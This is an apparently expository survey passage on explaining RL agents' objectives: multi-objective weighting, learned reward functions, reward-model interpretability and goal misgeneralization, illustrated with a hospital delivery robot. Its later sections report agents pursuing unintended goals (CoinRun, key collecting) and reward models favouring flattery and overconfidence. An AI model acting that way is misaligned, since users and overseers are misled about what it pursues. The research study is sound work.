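In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) trained a single *conditioned network* to handle changing weights on the objectives, because there are infinitely many sets of weights and an agent can't learn a separate policy for each. The network takes the state and the weights as input and outputs one Q-value per objective for each action. The agent picks the action whose Q-values have the highest weighted sum.

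After each step, the network's target for a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}), \qquad \mathbf{y}_\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w})$$

As in reward decomposition, one next action updates every objective, so the separate values all describe the same policy. The same experience can train the network for different weights, since the list of rewards doesn't depend on them. Abels and colleagues use each experience twice, once with the current weights $\mathbf{w}_t$ and once with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ drawn at random from those the agent has already met:

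$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_t} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}_t)\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_j} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}_j)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

The first term helps the agent adapt quickly to new weights, and the second keeps it from forgetting old ones.

They tested the network on Minecart, a game in which a cart uses fuel to collect two kinds of ore and sell them at its base. The weights represent prices, which either changed completely every 50,000 steps or drifted to new values over ten episodes. The table shows average regret, the difference between the best possible weighted return and the return the agent earned.

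| Agent | Rare, large changes | Frequent, gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| One network without the weights as input | 0.324 | 0.398 |
| Several networks, trained for different weights | 0.255 | 0.718 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current and past weights | 0.253 | 0.222 |

Storing a more varied set of past experiences reduced the last agent's regret under rare changes to 0.180.

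The network without weights as input shows that an agent's current priorities don't always explain its actions. When prices changed often, it settled on one policy and used it whatever the prices were, so even an accurate log of the prices wouldn't have explained its behaviour. An engineer can test a conditioned network for this problem by changing only the weights. The delivery robot should switch routes at a safety weight of about 43%. If it switches at 60%, its value estimates are wrong, and if it never switches, the weights don't explain its turn.

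Yang and colleagues made learning more efficient by letting each set of weights borrow from the others. Their target searches over other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ as well as actions:

$$(a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}'), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*)$$

If the robot discovers the long route while training with $w = 0.8$, for example, it can immediately use that discovery to update its values for $w = 0.6$. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, this method earned an average weighted return of 321, compared with 163 for the method of Abels and colleagues.

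Yang and colleagues proved that their update converges, but only to the correct weighted totals. At $w = 3/7$, both of the delivery robot's routes have a weighted total of about −3.4, so the list of separate values may be $(-3, -4)$ or $(-6, 0)$. An explanation based on that list could describe either route.

Researchers now train language models in a similar way. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their program shifts training towards the weights that the model currently handles worst, because a fixed selection leaves some trade-offs undertrained. Anyone who can see the prompt can read the model's assigned priorities, but they still have to test the model to find out whether it follows them.

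### Changing priorities during operation

A robot with a conditioned network can change its priorities as soon as the objective weights in the network's input change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is abundant and carefully when it is limited. A simple rule could set the weights from the battery reading.

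In *steering*, the agent instead switches between a few fixed policies to bring its average return towards a target. Suppose the hospital allows an average slip penalty of 2 points per trip. The robot could always use the side corridor, for a return of $(-5, -2)$. Alternating between the short and long routes would average $(-4.5, -2)$, which is equally safe and half a step faster. No single route achieves this, though alternating would break a rule that applied the same limit to every trip.

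Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) developed two algorithms of this kind, w-steering and Q-steering, in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*. Both did substantially better than fixed policies. Unlike Q-steering, w-steering requires advance knowledge of which states are certain to recur, such as the base where every trip starts.

Steering makes individual actions harder to explain. The robot may cross the spill on Monday and go round it on Tuesday, although the floor, the rewards and the target are the same. It acts differently because its running average has changed. A slip on Monday, for example, may have used up the allowance for Tuesday. An explanation of Tuesday's route should therefore cover earlier trips as well.

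In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent could adjust its priorities by watching its user. It would start with a default policy, interpret signals such as facial expressions, and then choose another policy from a stored set. It could also move along the Pareto front one policy at a time, which might seem more stable to the user but would make large changes slower.

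The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would have to behave badly before it could correct itself, and that automatic review might hide problems. They therefore suggest explaining to users how the agent makes these changes. If a patient frowns at the delivery robot's noise and the robot mistakes this for a complaint about safety, its log will correctly show a higher safety weight, but an explanation of its next detour would also have to include the misread frown.

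### How far these objectives are learned or derived

In most of this research, the component rewards are preset and only the weights vary. Abels and colleagues wrote the rewards for ore and fuel, and Yang and colleagues wrote those for Mario's coins, enemies and progress. In the main experiments, their programs drew the weights at random. *Conciliator Steering* also combines a preset reward function with the user's priorities.

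Weights that change during operation are a derived objective, but an agent can select them without learning. Harland and colleagues describe switching between stored policies as "strictly not a learning process", because the policies don't change.

Some agents learn how much weight to give each objective. Yang and colleagues gave a trained agent a new task with a single reward and had it search for the weights that earned the most reward. In one task, the agent moved through a tree to collect fruit with different nutrients. When only protein counted, the agent gave protein 96% of the weight after 15 episodes.

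The results for Super Mario were less clear. In each of five versions of the game, only one objective counted, and the agent had 100 episodes to find it. In two versions, it gave the largest weight to the wrong objective. When only defeating enemies counted, for example, it gave 39% to coins and 23% to enemies. Yang and colleagues still describe the inferred weights as well aligned with the true ones. The search is for weights that lead to high rewards, and these can differ from the weights that define the task. An explanation based on the inferred weights would then describe a useful strategy rather than the task's actual objective.

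*Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) presents a deep agent with a separate value network for each objective. During training, the agent updates a table of weights that represent how the objectives affect one another. An explanation that cites such weights should include the fact that they came from training, because no user chose them.

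The component rewards can also be learned. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a model that outputs a list of rewards. A teacher compares two short stretches of behaviour using given weights for the objectives, and the model learns rewards whose weighted sum predicts the teacher's choices. For the delivery robot, the teacher might say which of two trips is better if safety counts for 70%.

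Varying the weights also helps ensure that each reward measures its own objective. If every comparison used equal weights, a model that counted a slip as 8 points of lost time would predict the choices just as well as one that counted it under safety. With the first model, the bystander would hear that the robot was avoiding delay. Comparisons that give all the weight to one objective can prevent this error.

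Mu and colleagues report that agents trained on the learned rewards did better than agents trained on the true rewards in an energy storage task and on a simulated highway. Instead of a person, the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the handwritten rewards. With their settings, each round of questions required 3,000 comparisons. The experiments therefore show that the method can use consistent answers, but they don't test whether people could supply them.

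### Explaining a trade-off by comparing alternatives

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains a robot's plan by showing what the robot would gain and lose by choosing another. The robot drives through a building and tries to limit travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. It plans with a known map and known collision risks, and does not use deep reinforcement learning.

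For each objective, the program sets a target somewhat better than the current plan achieves, then searches for a plan that meets it with the smallest weighted loss on the other objectives. The target must differ enough from the current value, because two nearly identical plans wouldn't illustrate the trade-off. The program writes the explanation by filling in a template with the gain, the alternative plan, the loss, and a statement that the gain isn't worth the loss. If an objective can't be improved, the program reports that.

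For the delivery robot, the explanation would be that the short corridor would save 3 steps but add an expected 0.5 slips, and that the saving isn't worth it. The bystander can work out that the robot treats a slip as worse than a 6-step delay, but she can't tell whether the penalty is 8 or 20, since the explanation fits both. An alternative that the robot would accept can narrow the range. If it would cross a spill with a 30% risk of slipping to save 3 steps, it treats a slip as less bad than a 10-step delay, which rules out a penalty of 20.

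Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations with 99 online participants. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw the comparison with one to three alternatives.

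The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues also write that participants were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect, because odds are not probabilities. Their statistical model implies the following probabilities for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
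|---|---|---|
| Robot has the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Participants who saw the explanations were also more confident, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the robot's priorities were different, people were correct less often but about equally confident, so without help they may not notice that an agent has the wrong priorities.

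The task may have favoured the explanations. Participants had to decide whether a better plan existed, and the explanation sometimes showed them one and its results. They could then answer by adding up the costs, without understanding the robot's priorities, which they were never asked to identify.

A deep agent would also make the comparison less reliable. Sukkerd and colleagues could calculate the results of each alternative from a known model. With a conditioned network, an engineer can get alternatives by changing the weights on the objectives, but the network only estimates their returns. Zhan and Cao use a similar template with a deep agent and fill it with values from the agent's networks.

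### Comparing policies and behaviours

Someone choosing the weights needs a different explanation, because they are choosing between whole policies. Each policy may be a neural network, and its returns show little about how it behaves. Two policies for the hospital robot might both average six steps without a slip, even though one goes past the canteen and the other goes through the emergency ward.

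Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Navigating Trade-offs*. Their method summarises the set of policies by their returns and by important moments from each policy's behaviour. A hospital manager could then see that the two routes are different before choosing one. The summary helps the person who sets the priorities understand what the choice involves, but it doesn't explain why a policy turns left at a particular moment. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) also deals with choosing among policies.

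Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) argue in *TREX* that such summaries don't show which behaviours within a policy produce its trade-off. Their method removes one kind of behaviour at a time and measures the effect:

1. The trained agent acts under fixed weights, and the program records 25 episodes.
2. The program cuts the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and a neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers.
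3. A standard algorithm groups similar segments into clusters.
4. The researchers train one new policy on all the segments, and further policies that each leave out one cluster.
5. They compare the returns of these policies for each objective.

For objective $i$, the relative change from leaving out cluster $c$ is

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{\text{without } c}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}$$

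A cluster gets a high attribution score if leaving it out improves one objective and harms the other. One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with rewards for speed and for saving energy. With equal weights, the results were:

| Training segments | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 | |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | 0.488 |
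| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | 0.297 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | 0.394 |

These scores are the difference between the two relative changes. The paper's formula also multiplies each change by its weight, which would halve the scores here.

Leaving out cluster 0 raised the speed return by 34% and cut the energy-saving return by 15%. Videos showed the robot taking small, slow hops in this cluster and longer strides in the other two, so it seems to save energy by hopping. The paper's discussion section describes the opposite effect of removing cluster 0, but the table and the videos are consistent with each other.

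When speed had 75% of the weight, leaving out any one of six clusters changed each return by at most 5%. The behaviours may still have been important, since the new policy could have learned similar movements from the remaining segments.

The score can also be low for behaviour that serves both objectives. Another simulated robot earned rewards for moving along two axes. With equal weights on the two objectives, one of its clusters consisted of fast diagonal movement, and leaving it out reduced both returns by more than 13%. The cluster's attribution score was only 0.004, because the two reductions were almost equal.

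The explanations describe newly trained policies, which may differ from the original agent. In a swimming task that gave most of the weight to saving energy, the policy trained on all the segments had a return of 70 for the other objective, compared with 51 for the original agent. That gap was about as large as the biggest effect of leaving out a cluster. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the computation needed to train a new policy for every cluster. They checked the clusters by watching videos themselves, so it is still unclear whether the explanations would help other people understand an agent's trade-offs.

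## Explaining a reward function learned from people

Developers can often state a handwritten reward function in a line or two. A reward function learned from people is often a neural network, so even its developers have to interpret it before they can say what it rewards.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour. A program records how an expert performs a task and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour a good choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular version. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for the delivery robot could be arrivals, steps and slips. The program alternates between two operations:

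1. It finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights $\theta$, with a bonus for varying its actions.
2. It compares how often each feature occurs under this policy $\pi$ and in the demonstrations, and corrects the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\bar\phi_{\text{expert}} - \bar\phi_{\pi}\right)$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average count of each feature, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the expert is a porter who carries parcels along the same corridors. If the policy slips more often than the porter, the weight for slips becomes more negative.

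The bonus for varied actions lets the program treat some of the porter's choices as mistakes. At the junction, it assumes that the probability of each route grows exponentially with its Q-value. If the porter takes the long route on 73% of trips, the two Q-values differ by about 1 point. Given the designer's rewards for arrivals and steps, this difference implies a slip penalty of 8. The program learns much less from a porter who never takes the short route, because any penalty above 6 would make the long route better.

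### Learning from comparisons

People can recognise some behaviours that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. For these tasks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward network $\hat r$ that predicts the choice from the total reward of each clip $\sigma$:

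$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at each step. For pairs with a clear winner, training adjusts the network to minimise

$$-\sum \log \hat P(\text{chosen clip} \succ \text{rejected clip})$$

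The delivery robot's long trip has a total reward of 4, and a short trip with a slip has a total of −1. The formula predicts that hospital staff would prefer the long trip in 99.3% of comparisons. If they preferred it in only 88%, the totals would be 2 points apart, and the slip penalty would be 5.

The policy and the reward network train at the same time, and new clips come from the policy's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a new behaviour like the backflip. Mu and colleagues build on the same idea to learn several rewards at once.

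### Different rewards, same behaviour

More than one reward function can fit the same human data well. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. The early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already identified a large family of changes that never affect which policy is best. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with 0 for the state where the task ends. Then add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

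$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving, so over a whole trip the additions cancel except for the first state's potential:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping raises or lowers the return of every policy by the same amount.

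Suppose the cell just past the spill has a potential of 5 and every other cell has 0. The delivery robot doesn't discount, so it gains 5 points on entering that cell and loses 5 on leaving it:

| Trip | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Total, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no slip | −1, −1, +9 | −1, +4, +4 | 7 |
| Short route, slip | −1, −9, +9 | −1, −4, +4 | −1 |
| Long route | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 | The same | 4 |

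The short route is still worth 3 on average, and the robot still turns left. But someone who read the shaped rewards would see 4 points for getting across the spill and might well think the robot was supposed to cross it.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes that are safe in every environment. Other changes can be safe in a particular environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include changes that move reward between the possible results of a step while keeping the average the same. For example, if half of crossings end in a slip, deducting 4 points for every crossing has the same average effect as deducting 8 points for each crossing that ends in a slip.

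The two functions can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If new tyres reduce the risk of slipping to 10%, the short route is worth $7 - 0.1 \times 8 = 6.2$ with the slip penalty but still 3 with the crossing penalty. A robot retrained with the slip penalty would cross the spill, while one retrained with the crossing penalty would go round it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data can't distinguish such functions, the learned reward for actions whose effects have changed can be almost anything.

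They also work out what different kinds of human data leave undetermined about the reward function. The table omits rewards for steps that can never occur, and "mistakes" means errors that follow the exponential formulas above.

| Human data | What stays open | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without mistakes | Any change that keeps the same best actions | A slip penalty of 7 or 20 |
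| Demonstrations with mistakes | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the results of a step | 5 points on one cell, or 4 for crossing instead of 8 for slipping |
| Comparisons of whole trips, with mistakes | Potential shaping | 5 points on one cell |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with mistakes | Nothing | None |

Mistakes make the data more informative, because their frequency shows how far apart two options are in value. Staff who never made mistakes would always rank a short trip without a slip first, the long trip second and a short trip with a slip last. Any slip penalty above 3 produces that order. But the robot should cross the spill if the penalty is 4 and go round it if the penalty is 8, so comparisons of trips without any mistakes wouldn't determine which route the robot should take.

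These results assume unlimited data and people whose mistakes match the formula exactly, but real people's mistakes don't. Skalse and colleagues point out that most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless when the reward function is used to train an agent in the same environment. The ambiguity matters more for explanation, because a person reading a reward function looks at individual rewards as well as the behaviour they produce together.

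### Inspecting learned reward functions

If an agent trained on a learned reward function behaves badly, its behavior alone doesn't reveal whether the reward or the training was at fault. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) therefore applied saliency maps and handmade counterfactual inputs directly to the reward networks.

In one test, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a grid. The reward network received images from before and after each step. Saliency maps showed that it relied mainly on the second image, although it should have needed the first to find the goal, because the agent covers the goal on reaching it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise, and their counterfactual images supported this. The output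 was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent had just reached the first.

They then used this faulty network to train an agent on a grid with two goals. The agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, because the network still scored reaching a goal slightly higher than anything else. The fault would have mattered on a grid with an object that removed all the goals, because the network would have rewarded the agent for touching that object.

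Another network, trained on the submarine game Seaquest, mostly used the displayed score, which changes when the agent earns a point. In Breakout, where the score display updates one step late, the network used the ball. Michaud and colleagues trained these networks on the games' true rewards rather than on human judgements, which made the task easier than usual.

A saliency map treats all changes in a reward network's output as equally important. Doubling every reward would change the output a great deal but wouldn't affect any decision, while swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes could affect many. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried to use this structure instead of ignoring it. Their program searches for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, for example by minimising its average size:

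$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\bigr|$$

A second version minimises the changes in reward from one step to the next. When Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple handwritten reward by shaping, both versions recovered something close to the original. But on small grids, reward functions learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and the ones from demonstrations were further from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, simplification made the learned rewards much clearer but left some noise. Since it had removed pure shaping cleanly in the same task, the remaining noise was probably real error in what the networks had learned.

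The simplest equivalent isn't always the most informative, either. If the first version treats every possible step of the delivery robot's short route equally, it gives 7 points for crossing the spill without slipping, −1 for a slip and 0 for everything else, including arrival. Those numbers are smaller than the designer's and lead to the same choices, but people can't tell from them that the robot is making a delivery. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several simplified versions, which would help here.

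*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares behaviours instead of changing the rewards. The program shows part of an agent's path next to an alternative from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. If a car averages 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user might infer that the reward function discourages swerving. The criteria for choosing pairs include a clear difference in reward and a small difference in behaviour.

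Wehner and colleagues tested this on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations of rescues from a burning building, simulated on a grid. They trained a second neural network, as a stand-in for the human user, on 800 pairs and had it predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward function's actual outputs, so they accounted for at most about a third of the variation. Pairs chosen at random were much less useful. The test covered one reward function in one environment, and the researchers don't claim that people would learn as much from the pairs.

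Potential shaping can also make short comparisons misleading. The best algorithm in this experiment produced paths of fewer than three steps on average. After two steps without a slip, the delivery robot's short and long routes have both earned an average of −1 under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, the short route has earned 1.5. A user would conclude that the function favours crossing the spill, and would have to compare complete trips to find out that it does not.

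### Reward models for language models

The most widely used learned rewards now train language models. A *reward model* is usually a language model adapted to give a single score to a response. Developers use the same formula as Christiano and colleagues to fit it to people's choices between responses, then train another model to produce responses that score well. Researchers long had few reward models to study because the major laboratories did not release theirs.

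In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, up to about 256,000 in all. One model gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder". Near the bottom, among words like "killers", were "pathologist" and a word for Black people. Christian and colleagues suspect that such results are a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content. They also found large differences between models with similar training, so an explanation of one reward model can't substitute for an explanation of another.

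*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of these differences to the language models from which developers build reward models, rather than to the human judgements. The differences persisted when the researchers trained reward models on the same data but started from different language models. An explanation that cites only the people's choices would therefore be incomplete.

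Other researchers study the reward model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose score can be traced to a small number of readable features. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in an existing reward model.

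A reward model's score is an exact sum of contributions from its internal components, which resembles a reward decomposition. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the components that contribute most also have the largest effect on the score. For one pair of responses, a component in the last layer contributed most, at 5.6 points, but replacing its activity with its activity on the other response barely changed the score. Doing the same to a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another. Nadaf used only three pairs per model, and a change in an early layer naturally affects every later layer, but the results suggest that the size of a component's contribution may not show how much it affects the score.

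He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another, for example because the preferred response breaks a solution into ordered steps. Another model then rewrites both responses to test the explanation. If the explanation is right, adding the described behaviour to the worse response should raise its score, and removing it from the better one should lower that score. The researchers trained the explainer further on explanations that passed both checks. The table gives the range of results across three reward models.

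| Source of the explanation | Passed both checks |
|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer before training on the checks | 25–40% |
| RewardExplainer after training on the checks | 38–48% |

The best explanations pass about twice as often as those from the earlier method, but more than half still fail. Some failures may come from the rewriter, since it is difficult to change one feature of a text without changing others.

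Explanations can be useful at this success rate if researchers filter out the failures. He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six suspected biases in one reward model, including a preference for padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones with these features. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training and the rest from knowing the biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier efforts to remove them. A simple edit to the models' internal activity corrected some biases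 but not others.

This is real progress from the noisy grids of 2022. Researchers can now identify specific things that a large reward model scores highly and check them by experiment, though they still can't give a complete account of what any such model rewards.

### From the reward to the policy

Michaud and colleagues argue that objectives may be easier to understand than the behaviour that serves them. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to a strange city can't predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport but can predict that the friend will get there. That prediction depends on the friend actually heading for the airport. An explanation of a reward function describes what training rewarded, but the policy may pursue something else, so the explanation doesn't establish what the agent is aiming for.

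An agent's behavior can differ from what its learned reward function favors, partly because training is imperfect. Jenner and Gleave note that two reward functions with the same best policy can still produce different agents, because shaping makes a task easier or harder to learn. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the reward network also changes throughout training, so the finished network may differ from the one that rewarded the agent's early habits.

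The difference can also arise when the reward is right and training succeeds. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a reward network fitted to the hospital staff's choices ignores the colour of doors. A robot trained on that network could still have learned to head for green doors, and the auditor's explanation of the network would be the same whether or not the robot had learned this.

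## Inferring an acquired goal from behaviour

The robot that heads for green doors is invented, but real agents go wrong in the same way. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in several video games and distinguished it from a loss of competence. A delivery robot that bumps into walls in a new building has lost some of its competence, while one that drives smoothly to the wrong door is still competent but has the wrong goal.

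An agent's goal can misgeneralize even when the reward function is correct. When this happens, the agent receives little reward even from the function used to train it, unlike an agent that hacks its reward.

### The CoinRun experiment

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, which is the only way to earn points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

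An agent moving right will sometimes run into a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, which could mean that coins attracted it slightly. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a similar agent, which did 3.63% better than a baseline, may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

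When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and randomising its position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, agents collected coins anywhere even when training had varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level.

Other games needed more variation during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. When they instead varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on the corner unless the region was quite large.

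Agents can also acquire a goal that was only a means to the reward. In a third game, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitute goals partly because they encounter them more often than the reward.

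### A dock beside the delivery point

Suppose a charging dock stood beside the delivery point in every building where the delivery robot trained. The robot earned no reward for reaching the dock. But a robot that had learned to seek the dock would have made the same turns and earned the same reward as one that had learned to seek the delivery point, so we couldn't tell from any amount of training footage which goal the robot had learned.

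The robot then moves to a hospital where the dock is in the basement, and a porter finds it parked there with a full load of parcels. The designer explains this by quoting the reward function. The quotation is accurate, but the explanation is wrong because it suggests that the robot was trying to deliver the parcels and something prevented it. The porter might then waste time looking for a blocked corridor.

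A developer can tell people the reward function, as Dazeley and colleagues point out, but the reward function is consistent with every goal that would have earned the same reward in training. This is a serious problem for the premise that a preset objective needs no explaining. How far the reward function narrows down the robot's goal depends on how varied the training was, which users can rarely check.

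The premise is safer for an agent that works only in the environment where it was trained. The two candidate goals lead to the same behaviour there, so the designer's explanation leads to no false predictions. Most of the Atari agents in this field work only in their training environment, which may be one reason the premise seemed reasonable.

### Separating the candidate goals

The most direct way to infer an agent's goal is to find a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, and watch what the agent does. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level but left at least two candidates. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall that the coin had always been next to.

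Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test which goal the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which supports the hypothesis that its goal was to move right.

The agent's value estimates, which came from a separate part of its network called the critic, pointed to a different goal. On 950 game screens, the critic gave high values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall and fell once the agent had passed through.

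An explanation based on the critic would therefore have identified reaching the wall as the agent's goal, even though the policy kept going. It would also have labelled those expected points as reward for the coin, because the game has no other reward. This is the same error as the green-door robot's mislabelled reward bar, but in a real agent. Saliency maps of the critic gave some evidence of the problem, since they marked the wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered too.

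For the delivery robot, an engineer could put the dock at the end of one corridor and the delivery point at the end of another. If the robot drives to the dock, it isn't seeking the delivery point. It might be seeking the dock's green light or just turning left, so the engineer should also cover the light and swap the dock and the delivery point.

This method assumes that the engineer's list of candidate goals includes the right one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might also explain their agents' behaviour. The method also assumes that the agent stays competent in the altered situation, because an engineer can't infer a robot's goal from watching it get lost in an unfamiliar corridor.

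Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour evidently influenced its choice more than shape did. But neither object had appeared in training, so the training reward doesn't determine which one it should have chosen.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Researchers can calculate how well a candidate goal predicts everything the agent does, instead of looking for one decisive situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

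They write a candidate goal as a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number. They then predict how an agent with that goal would act at different levels of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid s,a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid s,a']}}$$

This has the same exponential form as the assumption about the porter's mistakes in inverse reinforcement learning. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and the higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably it picks the best action. The score is the advantage of the best such prediction over random guessing among $n$ actions:

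$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

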